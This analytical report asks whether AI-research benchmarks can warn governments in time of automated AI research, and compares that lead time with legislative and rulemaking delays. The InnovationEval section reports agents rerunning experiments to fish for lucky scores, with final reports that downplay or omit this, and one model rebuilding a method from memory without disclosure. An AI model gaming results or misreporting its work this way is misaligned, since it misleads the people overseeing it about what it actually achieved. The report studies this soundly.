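1. Models improve through better methods and through more training compute. Suppose each supplied half of the earlier growth. If compute keeps growing at the old rate, methods must improve three times as fast for the total to double, since 0.5 + 3 × 0.5 = 2.
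2. Finding better methods takes both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, progress rises with the square root of labour, so tripling it takes nine times as much labour. Cotra allows for methods improving two to three times as fast, which gives a range of four to nine.
3. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner. Cotra therefore thinks the help needed today may be closer to tenfold.

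Anthropic's staff informally report that AI speeds them up about 12-fold, which is close to Cotra's figure. But her calculation assumes that AI caused the doubling, so the match is only weak evidence that it did. Staff estimates are also unreliable. In a review on 8 May, METR (2026) criticised Anthropic's use of a staff survey, partly because earlier research had shown that it is hard to get calibrated answers to such questions.

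Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from the November assessment. METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its own findings depended on the redacted material. METR reports that Anthropic removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative", including estimates of algorithmic progress, details of bottlenecks and forecasts for future models. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers."

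That reason is plausible, since details of how one company sped up its research could help its competitors do the same. But a government without its own access to the redacted evidence has to rely on METR's judgment. Mowshowitz wants Congress to obtain the full report. Even the full report might not settle the matter, because METR writes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

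Other companies have allowed outside testing on similar terms. backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report* describes an exercise in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test internal models, and each company could approve which non-public evidence was released.

Reviews of companies' own reports also take time. METR's May review covered a risk report that Anthropic had issued in February, ten to 14 weeks earlier. METR noted in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* that the report drew on internal tests and monitoring that outsiders could not see.

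The next risk report, issued in August, covered models as of 15 July. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, METR judged it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. If so, the public learned of it 16 weeks after the 15 July cutoff. Most researchers involved at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking the models had not crossed the threshold by then, and METR agreed that their catastrophic risks were low.

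A government that wants to know whether research is speeding up, and why, should expect to wait months. Checking a single benchmark score can be much quicker. CORE-Bench's makers needed three days to check the result that led them to declare the benchmark solved.

### Scores that nobody has drawn out

A model may be able to reach a government's alert level long before anyone gets it to do so. On CORE-Bench, changing the scaffold nearly doubled Opus 4.5's score within weeks of the model's release. On MLE-bench, Famou-Agent took eleven weeks to go from below 50% to well above it with the same underlying model. A government that had set its alert at 50% and relied on that agent would have been alerted at least eleven weeks after the model became capable of reaching that score.

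Outside testers may also be unable to pay for the runs that produce a model's best score. Peter Wildeford, whom Mowshowitz quotes, points out that companies can run their models with vastly more computing power than the public can. A company might see a model pass the alert level in a long run while outside testers, using less computing power, find that it falls short.

The hidden ability does little harm while nobody has found the better scaffold, because the company isn't benefiting from it either. But once someone finds the scaffold, a company can start using it on all its research at once, without a new training run. The alert could then come at almost the same time as the company gains the capability.

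In these two examples, the delay ranged from a few weeks to nearly three months. Neither figure is typical, since researchers notice this delay only when a later attempt does much better.

### Noticing and interpreting the result

Officials then have to find the evidence and decide what it means. In November 2026, four documents published within nine days gave different impressions of whether Anthropic had reached its threshold for AI-accelerated progress:

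- **2 November:** Anthropic wrote in its amended prospectus that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.
- **5 November:** METR judged it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed the threshold by mid-July.
- **9 November:** In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, a report on the new model's abilities and risks, Anthropic wrote that it didn't consider the model to have met the threshold, though it was uncertain.
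- **10 November:** Anthropic announced in Anthropic's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) that it had met the threshold.

Zinner explains that the last two statements are compatible, since the system card assesses only Mythos 5.2 while the filing covers the progress Anthropic expects as a company, but an official would have had to know that. Zinner also found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page, so someone who followed only those would have missed the news.

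Small differences in wording between public and private reports can also matter. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its progress, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, the company considered it plausible that the overall factor exceeded two. METR calculated from the private figures that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97. An official who read only the public version could reasonably have concluded that a factor of two was still some way off.

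No study here measures how long officials take to notice and interpret a result. Any figure for this delay is therefore an assumption.

### Acting on a forecast

Anthropic made its announcement of 10 November because of how fast it was progressing overall and what it expected future models to do, not because of results from its current models. Its safety policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy, allows this because the threshold applies if the company observes or expects two years' worth of progress, at the earlier pace, in a single year. AI must also plausibly account for a substantial part of the speed-up, and the trend must seem likely to lead to still faster progress. A model that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost would also meet the threshold, but Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5.2 did not seem close to that.

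A score-based threshold triggers an alert when a model reaches the chosen score, while a forecast-based threshold triggers one when someone expects a model to reach that score within a set time. If a model reaches the score six months after the alert, as forecast, the government gains six months of warning.

But forecasts can also predict saturation too late. The August 2025 forecast for CORE-Bench put saturation 25 months away when it was four months away. An alert triggered by a forecast of saturation within a year would not have gone off, whereas one triggered by a score of 50% would have gone off that month. People's forecasts erred in the same direction in 2026. According to Mowshowitz, Ryan Greenblatt expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 that year.

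Scores are also easier to check, because anyone with access to a model and a public benchmark can repeat the test. Anthropic, however, did not explain in the filing which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected from them, or when. METR saw some of the forecasts, which Anthropic redacted. Outsiders therefore could not tell if a company announced a threshold too late or too early. A government could use both kinds of threshold and act on whichever is reached first, but it would have to accept more false alarms.

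### Reporting duties that reach internal models

Chan and colleagues find that mandatory reporting rules either don't adequately cover the use of AI for research inside companies or don't specify which indicators companies must report. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, illustrates the second problem. It requires large developers to send a state office, normally every three months, a summary of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. The law covers models before release, but it doesn't require developers to report benchmark scores or how much research AI systems do.

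Quarterly reports also add a delay. If a model is equally likely to reach the alert level at any point in the quarter, the next report is six weeks away on average and three months away at worst.

In November, securities law indirectly led Anthropic to disclose its internal expectations. A company that wants to sell shares to the public must describe its risks to investors, and Anthropic included the threshold announcement in its registration statement. But a company that isn't selling shares to the public doesn't have to file one, and a company that is can describe the risk in general terms, without scores.

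Other reporting is voluntary. Some leading companies track how much of their research is done by AI, but Chan and colleagues call the coverage incomplete and uneven. They propose standard indicators that companies would have to report to governments and outside auditors.

### Subtracting the delays from ten months

Suppose a government has ten months between when a model reaches the alert level and when automated AI research arrives. Only one figure in this example comes from a case with known dates.

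| Delay | Months | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Internal use before release | 2 | Assumption |
| Outside evaluation | 2.8 | METR at Anthropic, 12 August to 5 November 2026 |
| Finding a scaffold that brings out the score | 1 | Assumption, within the range of the two examples above |
| Officials noticing and interpreting the result | 1 | Assumption |
| Total | 6.8 | |

If the delays follow one another,

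usable warning = 10 − 6.8 = 3.2 months.

Some of these delays can overlap. If evaluators start work as soon as the company begins using the model internally, the first two delays together take 2.8 months instead of 4.8, even though the evaluation takes just as long. The usable warning then rises by two months, to 5.2.

The delays don't automatically shrink when AI progress speeds up. At the earlier pace, the warning might have been 20 months, of which 13.2 would have been usable after 6.8 months of delays. If progress doubles in speed and the delays stay the same, the warning halves to 10 months, but the usable part falls by about three-quarters, to 3.2 months.

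## Whether a saturated benchmark means research has been automated

A government that treats saturation as a sign of automated research can raise the alarm falsely, if models saturate the benchmark while AI research still needs people, or too late, if the effect it feared arrives before models saturate the benchmark. Both errors can happen in the same year, because "automated research" may mean either AI systems that carry out whole projects alone or AI systems that make human researchers much faster.

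### CORE-Bench after saturation

CORE-Bench offers the best evidence on false alarms, because four of its five creators kept studying it after agents had solved it. In *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) first checked whether the high scores were genuine. They used language models to search the agents' logs for suspicious steps, then inspected the flagged tasks by hand. Of the 45 tasks, 15 contained errors, such as wrong answer keys, and 20 allowed shortcuts, such as finding the answer in a file that came with the paper instead of running the code.

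Agents might therefore have saturated a broken test without mastering the skill. To find out, Nadgir and colleagues repaired or removed the faulty tasks and added ten new ones, for a total of 39. The best agent solved all of them, and several others missed only one. On a separate set of 19 tasks, mostly from engineering and physics, two of 12 agents solved all of them and the weakest solved 16. A perfect score on only 19 tasks could come from an agent whose true success rate is as low as 83%. But agents can clearly rerun most papers' code, including in fields the original benchmark left out.

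CORE-Bench tests whether AI can rerun a study's code on the study's own data. This is a small part of research, as the benchmark's makers pointed out when they launched it in 2024. *Can AI automate computational reproducibility?* calls it "a far more limited task than replication", which requires running the experiments again. The makers presented CORE-Bench as a first step towards measuring harder research tasks. A government that took its saturation in December 2025 as proof that AI could do research would have raised a false alarm.

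Agents also still need someone to check their answers. Nadgir and colleagues ran five agents five more times each and asked them how confident they were. The agents succeeded 93% of the time but reported an average confidence of 32%, and no agent's confidence distinguished its right answers from its wrong ones better than chance. A company that wanted to catch the 7% of wrong answers would therefore have to check every answer. This may be a bigger obstacle to replacing people than the last few points of accuracy.

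The scaffold also still affected scores. GPT-5.4 solved 95% of the corrected tasks in OpenAI's scaffold Codex, but only 51% in CORE-Agent. Claude Opus 4.6 solved all of them in CORE-Agent, so that scaffold doesn't lower every strong model's score. Opus 4.5 scored 82% in both CORE-Agent and an open-source scaffold, but the two runs had different outcomes on 12 of the 39 tasks. With the better scaffold for each task, Opus 4.5 would have solved them all.

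### A small trial with people

High scores don't show how much an agent helps a researcher, so Nadgir and colleagues also ran a randomized trial. Five of them, all with a master's degree in data science, tried to reproduce one result from each of 20 papers in machine learning and social science. Each person attempted ten papers, five with GPT-5.4 in Codex and five without any generative AI, with up to three hours per paper.

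Manual sessions lasted 2.11 times as long as sessions with the agent. The true difference is probably larger, because five of the 25 manual sessions reached the time limit and none of the sessions with the agent did. In 19 of the 25 sessions with the agent, it did all the work once a person had started it. In the other six, people stepped in, sometimes with a minor suggestion and once to correct major errors. The trial measured the length of whole sessions, so people who left the agent alone may have saved much more than half of their own working time.

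Five participants are too few to show whether other researchers would gain as much. The trial measured how quickly people finished but not how often they were right, because no one had a verified answer for each paper. Still, it suggests that an agent near the top of the benchmark roughly doubles the speed of the task the benchmark covers. The agent's effect on a whole research project depends on how much of the project consists of that task.

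### Agents that run the whole project

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) tested complete projects more directly. Its evaluation, InnovationEval, asks an agent to invent a training technique that beats a strong existing method, implement it, run the experiments, analyse the results and keep improving it. Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol each had 3,000 GPU-hours (equivalent to 3,000 hours on a single data-centre chip) and no internet access.

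The agents were scored against Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a technique from a recent paper that neither agent had seen. In SDPO, a model teaches itself from its previous mistakes. A score of 0% means no better than the existing method, and 100% means as large an improvement as SDPO's.

Fable 5's technique brought no improvement. Sol's reached 35% on a generous reading, but it made training much slower. When Owen and Bye compared the techniques after similar training times and counted only the gains that the task allowed, Sol's figure fell to 15%. Even that gain seems to have come from copying methods it already had access to.

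Both agents also made their results look better than they were by repeating nearly identical training runs until chance produced a higher score. Their transcripts show they knew this would inflate the result. Fable 5 wrote that it was rerunning "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved versions of the model that happened to score well. Its final report mentioned the reruns only in passing, and Sol's left them out. A company that counted its agents' reported successes would therefore overestimate how much research they were doing.

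Newer models, whose training data probably included the SDPO paper, were released before Owen and Bye finished, but they still fell short of the paper's result. GPT-6 Astra scored highest by partly rebuilding SDPO from memory, without disclosing this. Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO but gave up after several disappointing experiments. In a separate test, Fable 5 was given the paper's text and also failed to match the original result. The agents therefore had trouble both thinking of a good idea and making one work.

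InnovationEval has covered only one paper so far, and that paper is a published success. Most human attempts to invent a training technique probably fail, so a typical researcher with the same chips and time might also score well below 100%. The result is good evidence that these agents couldn't reliably replace the people who make such discoveries, but weaker evidence of how they compare with an average researcher.

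### Authors grade an agent's answer to their own question

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) used a method they call a shadow evaluation. They took two papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but had not made public. They gave an agent each paper's research question, and the original authors graded its answer as they would a conference submission. The agent couldn't look up the findings, and the graders had already spent months on the same question.

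One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them. The other was how to detect when the kind of data given to a tabular model has changed. Claude Opus 4.8, running in the open-source scaffold OpenClaw, had six days for each question, $3,000 of model usage, rented chips and full web access.

The researchers gave the two papers 2 and 1 out of 6, a "reject" and a "strong reject". But the agents had done all the engineering without help, including running hundreds of experiments and repairing crashing machines. Before seeing any results, nine of 11 colleagues had underestimated the agents' engineering, predicting that they would get stuck in a loop of errors.

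Most of the agents' problems came from poor judgment. Their first ideas resembled the authors' own, but they tested them on small or hand-picked data and dropped them too early. On the personas question, the agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. AI reviewers pointed out many of the problems the authors later raised, but the agents added caveats instead of redesigning the experiments. Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the projects with GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra in Codex, nearly all the same failures appeared.

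This account of the engineering looks more favourable than InnovationEval's, but the two tests involved different tasks. Getting an experiment to run is easier than working out whether a bad result comes from a bad idea or a mistake in the code. Fable 5.1 may have faced that harder problem when it abandoned SDPO. The two studies also differ on honesty, since Kirgis and colleagues found no hidden or misrepresented results. Their agents had no single score to raise, which may have removed the incentive to repeat runs until one scored well by chance.

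Two papers are a tiny sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written the answers. They may also have preferred their own approach. Ordinary peer review would have hidden the authorship, but it is also flawed. Kirgis and colleagues note that NeurIPS twice had separate committees judge the same papers, and the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. A developer can also submit many AI-written papers and announce only the accepted ones.

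AI reviewers would be cheaper, but it is unclear whether they notice the right faults. In *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026), two models reviewed five papers by autonomous agents and mostly placed them at the level of a workshop, which is usually easier to get into than a main conference. The models scored correctness at 4.4 and 3.8 out of 5, but novelty at 3.0 and 2.2. The human authors in the shadow evaluations scored originality higher than quality on both papers they read. Those were different papers, so the models' scores may also have been right. But a government shouldn't rely on AI reviewers for an alert until someone has compared them with experts on the same papers, including some good ones.

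### METR's tasks that need judgment

METR's capability update of November 2026 added tasks without an automatic check. In one, models had to design new tests of AI systems, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America. In another, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Designing a useful test is close to what AI researchers do, because it requires deciding what is worth measuring and what would count as evidence. Scoring philosophical arguments is further from their work. Neither result means that models' judgment has stopped improving, and Kinniment and colleagues found that models are also getting better at hard-to-score tasks. A count of zero useful designs doesn't measure how close the best one came. If METR's staff graded each design on a scale, they might see progress before the first success.

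### How research can speed up before agents can do it alone

A company can use an agent that fails at whole projects. The researcher chooses the question and judges the results, while the agent writes code and runs experiments. Suppose agents take over a share f of the researcher's working time and make that part s times as fast. The whole project then speeds up by

overall speed-up = 1 / [(1 − f) + f/s]

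The table uses invented values for both.

| Share of the work agents take over | Speed-up on that share | Overall speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2 times | 1.03 times |
| 50% | 2 times | 1.3 times |
| 50% | 10 times | 1.8 times |
| 80% | 10 times | 3.6 times |

The first row might describe a researcher who spends two hours of a 40-hour week rerunning other people's code. Halving that time saves only one hour a week. In the last row, research moves more than three times as fast, though people still do a fifth of the original work. The same agents might score zero in every row on a benchmark that gives credit only for complete projects.

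The formula also limits the overall speed-up to two if agents do half the work, however fast they are. A tenfold speed-up requires them to do at least 90% of it. Researchers can partly get around this limit by changing how they work. If experiments take little effort, a team might try 20 mediocre ideas instead of spending weeks choosing one, which turns a problem of judgment into one of engineering. But experiments also need computing power, which agents don't provide, so a real company may gain less than the formula suggests.

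Most of the researchers interviewed for Owen (2024), *Automation of AI R&D*, expected that solving the engineering benchmarks of the time would significantly speed up AI research, although they thought engineering was easier to automate than coming up with ideas.

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes an early experiment that randomly assigned participants to work with either Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6 and gave them eight hours to make a training script run faster. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as the Opus group did in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. The pilot covered only one, easily measured task, and it compared two models rather than work with and without AI. But it shows that a better model helped people on a task they still directed.

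OpenAI's own figures fit this picture of fast but uneven help. Its *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reports that the company has built an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined tasks under human direction. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'*, reports the company's estimate that agents do three days of work for every day its researchers do. The agents may be doing work that matters less, so this doesn't make research four times as fast. OpenAI expects overall progress to lag behind its measures of activity.

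By November, OpenAI's agents were finishing 46% of two- to four-hour research tasks without help, according to Udinmwen (2026), *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running trained models). Figures in Naam imply that the agents reached 80% success only on tasks of about 12 minutes. Such agents are most useful to someone who can spot a failure quickly and try again, and much less useful to a company that wants to leave them unsupervised for a week.

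### Why little innovation and fast progress can both be real

In October, agents achieved at most 15% of SDPO's gains before they could have learned about the paper. A month later, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI. Both findings can be right for several reasons, even though they seem to conflict.

Agents in InnovationEval worked alone, whereas Anthropic's researchers can supply the ideas and stop experiments that aren't working. Progress at AI companies may also require fewer new ideas than publishing at an academic conference does. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that nobody outside the companies knows how much of their progress depends on open-ended research rather than on steadily improving a known score. If Clark is right that most progress comes from enlarging working systems and fixing what breaks, agents could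 speed up much of that progress without inventing anything like SDPO.

A less alarming explanation is that the acceleration is narrower than it looks. The doubled pace applies to well-specified tasks, and Epoch AI also found acceleration mainly in work that computers can check. Models could be improving twice as fast at such tasks but much more slowly at choosing what to investigate. In that case, companies would have sped up the progress that benchmarks measure best, and full automation would be further away than the trend suggests.

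Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, draw a very different conclusion from the speed-up at Anthropic. They now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows progress. The term means roughly that a company would rather have only AI researchers than the best human researchers without AI. Three months earlier, the most bullish of them had given this a 50% chance of happening before 2029.

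They changed their forecast because of an estimated speed-up, while agents were still failing tests of whole projects. This is reasonable if the speed-up compounds, though Cotra warns that naively extrapolating from that assumption leads to superintelligence within a year. The gains could also fade once agents have taken over the easily checked work and human judgment limits progress. Repeating InnovationEval and the shadow evaluations with each new generation of models would help to show whether the gains are compounding or fading, and both groups plan to do so.

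PostTrainBench illustrates the risk of a late alert. In November 2026, its best listed score was still well below that of the developers' official versions. A government that had set its alert level at the official versions' score would have had no alert by the time METR published its estimate. The alert would have been late for a government worried that AI would speed up research faster than officials could follow, but it might still have come in time for one worried about AI doing research without people.

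### Whether organisations slow things down

Kapoor and colleagues call AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but they argue that how fast it affects society will depend on how fast people and organizations change. They give the example of medicine, where AI may speed up drug discovery but clinical trials would still take years unless institutions found faster ways to test drugs safely. On this view, even a correct alert about automated research could come long before the largest effects reach the public.

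Research inside an AI company may face fewer obstacles of this kind. A hospital has to approve a new tool, train its staff and satisfy regulators, while an AI company can give its researchers a new model as soon as the model is ready. OpenAI reports that its researchers' daily work changed substantially within a year, and that their use of coding agents grew faster than other teams' use. Researchers are also well placed to notice what an agent does badly and fix it.

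Companies have bottlenecks too. They have limited chips for experiments, and people still set priorities and decide whether to scale up or release a system. Someone also has to catch misleading reports like those from InnovationEval. These limits could slow research a good deal and still give a government less time than clinical trials would, because a company can loosen many of them itself by buying more chips or checking less.

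Kapoor and colleagues' position is therefore more reassuring about jobs or medicine than about oversight of AI companies. They accept that AI could automate AI research, and want to measure progress towards it for early warning. They propose frequent tests on long, messy tasks because most existing evaluations use tasks with checkable answers.

### What a saturation date can be taken to show

A saturation date is good evidence of when agents became able to do the tasks in a benchmark, if someone has checked that the agents didn't use shortcuts and has tested them on new tasks. CORE-Bench's high scores held up under both checks. From about December 2025, a company could expect agents to rerun most well-documented research code, with a person checking the answers.

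The date a benchmark saturates is a poor guide to when agents will be able to do research alone. Agents still fell far short on InnovationEval ten months after they solved CORE-Bench. The gap between CORE-Bench's saturation and full automation is therefore at least ten months, and nobody yet knows its full length. Adding ten months to another benchmark's saturation date would not reliably predict when research will be fully automated, because a test of choosing research questions might saturate much closer to full automation than a test of rerunning code.

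Research can speed up before a benchmark is saturated. The faster period in METR's assessment began in October 2025, about two months before CORE-Bench was solved, though AI may have caused only part of the early speed-up. A government that waited for saturation before looking for a speed-up would have started too late to catch its beginning.

As Wijk and colleagues argued for RE-Bench, scores far below those of experts can help rule out full automation. But agents with such scores could already be making experts two or three times as fast.

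## How long legislatures and agencies take to respond

Response times are hard to measure exactly, because official records rarely show when a government decided to act. The response times in the table below therefore start from the first formal step, such as the introduction of a bill. Actual response times are longer. For example, the European Commission set out its plans for regulating AI in a white paper in February 2020, 14 months before it proposed the EU's AI Act.

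Measures also take effect in stages. A law may be in force for a year before companies have to comply, and another year may pass before a regulator can fine them for violations. The table gives the months from the first formal step to each stage. Dates after early December 2026 are scheduled.

| Measure | First formal step | Adopted | In force | Duties apply | Enforcement begins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
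| EU AI Act, duties on general-purpose models | April 2021 | 38 | 39 | 51 | 63 |
| EU AI Act, duties on stand-alone high-risk systems | April 2021 | 38 | 39 | 79 (originally 63) | 79 |
| EU Digital Omnibus, which postponed those high-risk duties | November 2025 | 8 | 8 | 12 (new bans) | 12 |
| California SB 1047 | February 2024 | Vetoed at 8 | – | – | – |
| California SB 53 | January 2025 | 9 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
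| New York RAISE Act | March 2025 | 9 (amended at 13) | 22 | 22 | 22 |
| US Take It Down Act, duties on online platforms | June 2024 | 11 | 11 | 23 | 23 |
| Ordinary US agency rule (median of 16 cases) | Start of work | 41 | 42 to 43 | Varies | Varies |
| US Executive Order 14110, reporting by AI developers | October 2023 | 0 | 0 | 3 | Revoked at 15 |
| US AI chip export rule | January 2025 | 0 | 0 | 4 (planned) | Dropped at 4 |

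SB 53 took 12 months, the fastest of the laws that put duties on developers of advanced AI. Only the two executive measures listed at the bottom were faster, and a new president dropped both.

### The EU AI Act

The AI Act is the EU's general law on AI, with stricter duties for riskier uses. The Commission proposed it in April 2021, a year and a half before ChatGPT was released. The proposal had no specific duties for general-purpose models, which can write, program and answer questions on almost any subject. The European Parliament and the member states' governments added those duties during the negotiations. Parliament voted for its version in June 2023, and the duties began to apply 26 months later. By adding them to a bill already under negotiation, lawmakers put them in place in about half the time the whole law took.

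Negotiators reached a political deal on the EU AI Act in December 2023, which settled most of the arguments. Lawyers and translators then had to finish the text, and the European Parliament and the Council had to vote on it. According to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*, the Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, with its duties phased in afterwards. The duties on general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025, 20 months after the deal, but the Act delayed the Commission's enforcement powers, including fines, until 2 August 2026. Companies whose models were already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

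Dates can slip even after a law is in force. The duties on high-risk systems, such as software for sorting job applications, were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the technical standards that companies needed were late. On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed amendments called the Digital Omnibus on AI. The Omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the original deadline, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). Leaseurope's *New application dates high-risk AI system rules* gives the new start dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into products.

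The Commission's proposal did not change the start date for general-purpose models, according to *EU AI Act Digital Omnibus (Proposal November 2025)* (2026). Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that the final text also gave a larger enforcement role to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises those models.

The EU passed the Omnibus in about a fifth of the time it needed for the Act. The Omnibus was a narrower text with a hard deadline, and companies had little reason to fight a postponement. But it also banned AI systems that make non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* by AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator. These bans have applied since 2 December 2026, barely a year after the Commission presented the package. The EU can therefore restrict AI within about a year when a suitable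 bill is already moving and few people would defend what it bans.

### California and New York

State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047, California's first attempt to regulate advanced AI, in February 2024. The bill would have required developers of models costing more than $100 million to train to write safety plans and keep the ability to shut the models down. The legislature passed it in August, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September, objecting that it singled out models by their size and cost, regardless of whether anyone used them for something risky.

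Newsom asked a group of experts for advice, and Wiener introduced SB 53 in January 2025. It mainly requires developers to publish their safety practices and report certain risks and incidents. Newsom signed it that September. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) describes it as the first state law to require standardised safety disclosures from developers of advanced models. The law took effect on 1 January 2026, the usual date for new Californian laws. The legislature can make an urgent law take effect immediately with a two-thirds vote in each house.

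SB 53's 12 months understate how long California could take to respond to a new alert. Lawmakers had already spent most of 2024 debating the same subject, and the experts' report came out while SB 53 was before the legislature. Counting from the introduction of SB 1047, California took almost 23 months to put duties on these developers, and SB 53 was milder than SB 1047, which Newsom had vetoed.

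New York legislators introduced the RAISE Act in March 2025 and both chambers passed it in June, but Governor Kathy Hochul did not sign it until 19 December. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes her complaint that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". By the time she signed it, lawmakers had agreed with her to amend it.

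According to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, lawmakers introduced the RAISE Act amendment on 6 January 2026, and Hochul signed it on 27 March. The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services that can write further rules, so companies may not know all the details even then.

The law also changed during the extra months of delay. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, the amendment cut the maximum penalties by nine-tenths, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A strong bill introduced after an alert may therefore be much weaker by the time it takes effect.

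### Congress

Congress had passed no general law on advanced AI by early December 2026, and much of its debate was about whether states should be able to pass their own. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ban on enforcing state AI laws from a budget bill. On 11 December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that tells federal agencies to challenge state AI laws. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) reports that the order targets laws that stand in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard". The order can't repeal California's SB 53 or New York's RAISE Act, but a successful lawsuit could stop either state from enforcing its law.

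A new Congress meets in January 2027, and any bill that has not passed by then lapses. Its supporters have to reintroduce it and take it through every stage again.

The Take It Down Act, a narrower federal law, requires online platforms to remove intimate images published without consent, including AI-made ones, within 48 hours of a valid request. Senators introduced it in June 2024 and the Senate passed it in December, but it lost several months because the House did not vote on it before that Congress ended. The next Congress passed a new version, which became law in May 2025. The law gave platforms another year to prepare, so their duties began 23 months after the bill was first introduced. Hardly anyone in Congress opposed the bill, which the House passed 409 to 2. A law restricting how companies do AI research would almost certainly face more opposition.

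Averaging only the laws that passed makes legislatures look faster than they are, because it leaves out SB 1047 and the broad AI bills in Congress, none of which took effect. Similarly, counting only benchmarks that have already saturated makes benchmarks look shorter-lived than they are.

### An ordinary US agency rule, step by step

A legislature can leave the details to an agency, which may then act without a new law. In the United States, most agency rules go through a process called notice and comment. *Federal Rulemaking* (2009), a study by Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), describes the stages. The Administrative Procedure Act and later laws and orders set the minimum periods.

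1. Officials identify a problem, gather evidence and get their managers' approval to start. This has no fixed length.
2. They draft the rule and analyse its likely costs and benefits.
3. If the rule is significant, a White House office, the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), reviews the draft. It generally has up to 90 days.
4. The agency publishes the proposal and invites comments. The Act sets no minimum length for this stage, but an executive order from 1993 recommends at least 60 days in most cases.
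5. The agency considers the comments, revises the rule and sends it back to OIRA, which again has up to 90 days.
6. The agency publishes the final rule. It normally takes effect at least 30 days later, or 60 days later for a "major" rule, such as one with a yearly economic effect of $100 million or more.

For a major rule, two full OIRA reviews, a 60-day comment period and a 60-day wait add up to 300 days, or about ten months, not counting the time needed to draft the rule and read the comments. Ten months isn't a strict minimum, because OIRA can finish its reviews sooner.

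A rule that made AI companies report their benchmark scores would probably also need clearance from the White House budget office. The Paperwork Reduction Act requires agencies to invite comments and get this clearance before they collect new information from the public. Officials told GAO that the Act's requirements were among those that took the most resources.

Agencies do not always observe the last wait. A major rule is supposed to take effect no sooner than 60 days after the agency has published it and both houses of Congress have received it. GAO's *Congressional Review Act* (2026) examined 462 major rules from January 2021 to January 2025. For 119 of them, agencies set an earlier effective date without claiming an exception, and 43 of those rules allowed less than 30 days.

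Most of the delay comes before the final wait. GAO's 2009 study followed 16 rules from the start of work to publication. Two of the totals printed in its chart are wrong, so the averages below use the sums of the separate stages instead.

| Agency (four rules each) | Start of work to proposal | Proposal to final rule | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Securities and Exchange Commission | 0.7 years | 0.6 years | 1.3 years |
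| Department of Transportation | 1.5 years | 1.8 years | 3.3 years |
| Environmental Protection Agency | 4.0 years | 1.5 years | 5.5 years |
| Food and Drug Administration | 4.4 years | 2.6 years | 7.0 years |

The 16 rules took just over four years on average, but two very slow ones at the Food and Drug Administration raise that figure. The median was about three years and five months. The quickest rule, on electronic forums for shareholders, took eight months, and the slowest, on the labelling of prescription drugs, took nearly 14 years. Six of the 16 took less than two years.

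About three-fifths of the total time passed before the agencies published a proposal. Shortening the comment period would therefore save much less time than having a draft ready.

GAO warns that the cases don't represent all rules, and the starting dates are the agencies' own estimates. The rules also all date from 2006 to 2008. Newer figures are lower, partly because researchers start counting at different points. Legal Planet's *The Slow Pace of Rulemaking* (2016) reports a study by the campaign group Public Citizen, which counted from a rule's first appearance on the government's list of planned rules. Rules with large economic effects took about two and a half years on average. The average was more than four years when the agency had first published an early notice asking for views, though agencies may use such notices mainly for rules that would be difficult anyway.

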